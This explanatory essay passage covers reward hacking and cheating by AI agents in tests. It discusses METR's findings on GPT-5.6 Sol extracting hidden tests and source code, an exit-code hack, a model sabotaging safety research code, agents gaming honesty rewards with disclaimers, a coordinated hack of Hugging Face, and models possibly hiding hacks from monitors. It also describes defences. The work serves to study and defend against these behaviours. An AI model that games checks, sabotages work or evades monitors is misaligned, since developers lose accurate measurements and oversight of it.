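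In one hack, an agent ended the test program early with the exit code that normally signals success. The checking program received the same code whether every test had passed or none had finished. A count of completed tests would have distinguished the two cases. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a coding-agent benchmark with such a safeguard, which gives no reward if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

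Once the model had learned to hack, it also behaved worse on tasks unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. After ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent.

This last result is the most relevant to human feedback. Feedback on the chats could be accurate and still leave the agent's other behaviour uncorrected, because it didn't cover that behaviour. More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model during the coding tasks that hacking was acceptable, which reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent even though the hacking continued. The wider misbehaviour therefore depended partly on how the training presented the hacks, not only on the checks that failed to catch them.

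### A time horizon between 11 and 270 hours

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR summarises these abilities with a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

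In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested before release, than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden test suite. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

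The estimated horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success and 67 percent if the cheating attempts are left out. The first figure puts the horizon below eight hours and the other two put it above.

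Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scorer by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, much as filtering out unidentified squares left the gridworld agent with an unrepresentative sample. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far above the range METR tested.

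METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons double every four months, and at that rate a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to review the post, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

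Usually in this subject, the evaluator lacks information that the agent has, as with the installer. In the hidden tests, METR instead withheld information from the agent, which found ways to get it. Gaming a score can also lead agents to act outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's account that reward gaming contributed to the hack.

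### Planted opportunities to cheat

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to work out afterwards which attempts were dishonest. Phan and colleagues made this easier in *CheatBench*, a set of test tasks for agents, by planting opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent competes in a tournament to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The photograph's metadata mentions a file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is allowed, but trying to read or use the file counts as cheating. For most tasks, a language model or a classifier labels the record of what the agent did.

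The overall score across ten categories ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. Reminders to work independently often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it.

The rates depend on the tools and the wording of the task as well as the model. Muse Spark 1.3's rate on the nine categories that use tools rose from 42 to 97 percent when it ran with a general-purpose set of tools instead of its developer's own software. In a chess task, Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best chess algorithms with one to demonstrate ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. An agent asked to beat the best algorithms might reasonably think it is allowed to use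 a chess engine. Whether an action is cheating depends on what the user would accept, which a program that checks only who won can't determine.

A low rate doesn't prove that an agent is honest either, because Phan and colleagues can count only the opportunities they planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) similarly plants hidden solutions and test files. Every case it flags is a real access to one of these files, but it doesn't count other hacks, so its rates are a lower bound.

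### How much this shows about human feedback

METR's scorers were all automated, but the cases share part of the mechanism that Lang and colleagues describe, because the scorer often received the same information from a hack as from a genuine success. METR's reviewers, who could read the code and the agent's own account, often recognised the hack easily. The extra information led to better verdicts, although the reviewers also used judgement that the scorers lacked.

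There is weaker evidence that agents will game human judges as they game automated checks. METR predicts similar behaviour wherever an agent can earn reward by convincing a judge, but it also thinks its test environments are closer to those where models learn to get high scores than to those used for RLHF. A developer might therefore produce an agent that games unit tests but is fairly honest in conversation, as happened after chat training in the Anthropic study.

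*CheatBench* includes a sycophancy category, which measures how far an agent shifts a probability estimate towards a user's stated view or financial interest. This allows a rough comparison between sycophancy and other kinds of cheating. Grok 4.7, which cheated most overall, scored 11 for sycophancy, and Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated least, scored 10. Across the nine agents, the correlation between sycophancy and the average of the other categories is about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few agents. These results don't establish whether pleasing a user and cheating on a task share a cause.

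Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. The agents also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They were adapting their writing to whoever might be judging it, but the disclaimers were visible, so the fault was in what the reward counted as honest.

People and models will probably keep judging the work that programs can't check. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning suits such work less well, because nobody can define success clearly or confirm it quickly. Deciding what to research next is an example. Evidence from unit tests is least informative about these tasks, where an evaluator's limited view would matter most.

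### One failure of measurement or several

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that failures like these are a single problem. The paper defines evaluation blindness as a system failure in which the measurement looks the same as it would if the system worked, and no other measurement in use reveals the difference. This definition covers both a policy that games its reward model and a lawyer's failure to notice that ChatGPT had invented the cases in a legal brief.

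A good argument for this view is that training responds only to the score, so it reinforces a bad episode with a high score in the same way whatever produced the score. The inequality between evaluation errors and lost value doesn't depend on the cause either. In every case, the developer can discover the problem only by using a measure of success that isn't part of the reward.

The boundary also depends partly on how the case is described. METR had access to the source code of o3's kernel, but its scorer ran the code without checking where the output came from. One could say that the scorer lacked information about the code, or that METR had the information and wrote a rule that ignored it, since both descriptions fit the same program and scores.

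Bajaj calls blindness structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable check was possible but nobody had deployed it. Developers need to know which kind they are dealing with, because incidental blindness only requires adding the missing check, while structural blindness requires a new kind of measurement.

To prevent tampering, the grader in *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds the agent's program from its source code and runs it without permission to write to the reward file or read the expected outputs. It also stops the agent's processes before computing the reward. These measures protect the check but do not make it more thorough.

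Other defences give the grader more information. Some tasks require the agent to replace outdated functions, which produce warnings when the program runs. The grader captures these warnings inside the running program, where the agent's settings can't turn them off. The same kind of defence would have worked against the installer that discarded its error messages.

An agent can also pass public tests by writing code that works only on the inputs it has seen. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signs of this, such as code that behaves differently when it detects the name of a test file. Such code gives the same results as a correct program on the public test inputs, so *Multi-step SWE* adds altered tests whose expected outputs the agent has never seen.

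None of these defences would have helped with the excessive disclaimers, because a protected grader with a complete record would still have rewarded them. Anthropic would have had to change what earned the reward.

Penalising an agent whenever a language model monitor reports a hack can make reward hacking worse. If the monitor misses some hacks, the agent still gets rewarded for those and learns to prefer them. METR recommends using the monitor to find the loophole and then closing it in the scoring program, which removes the reward for the hack even if the monitor would miss it next time.

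Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which reward hacking ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rate as low as 0.8 percent may mean that a model has largely stopped hacking or that it has learned to avoid detection. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that the second possibility could make it more worried if later models misbehaved much less, and that a test before release can't rule it out.
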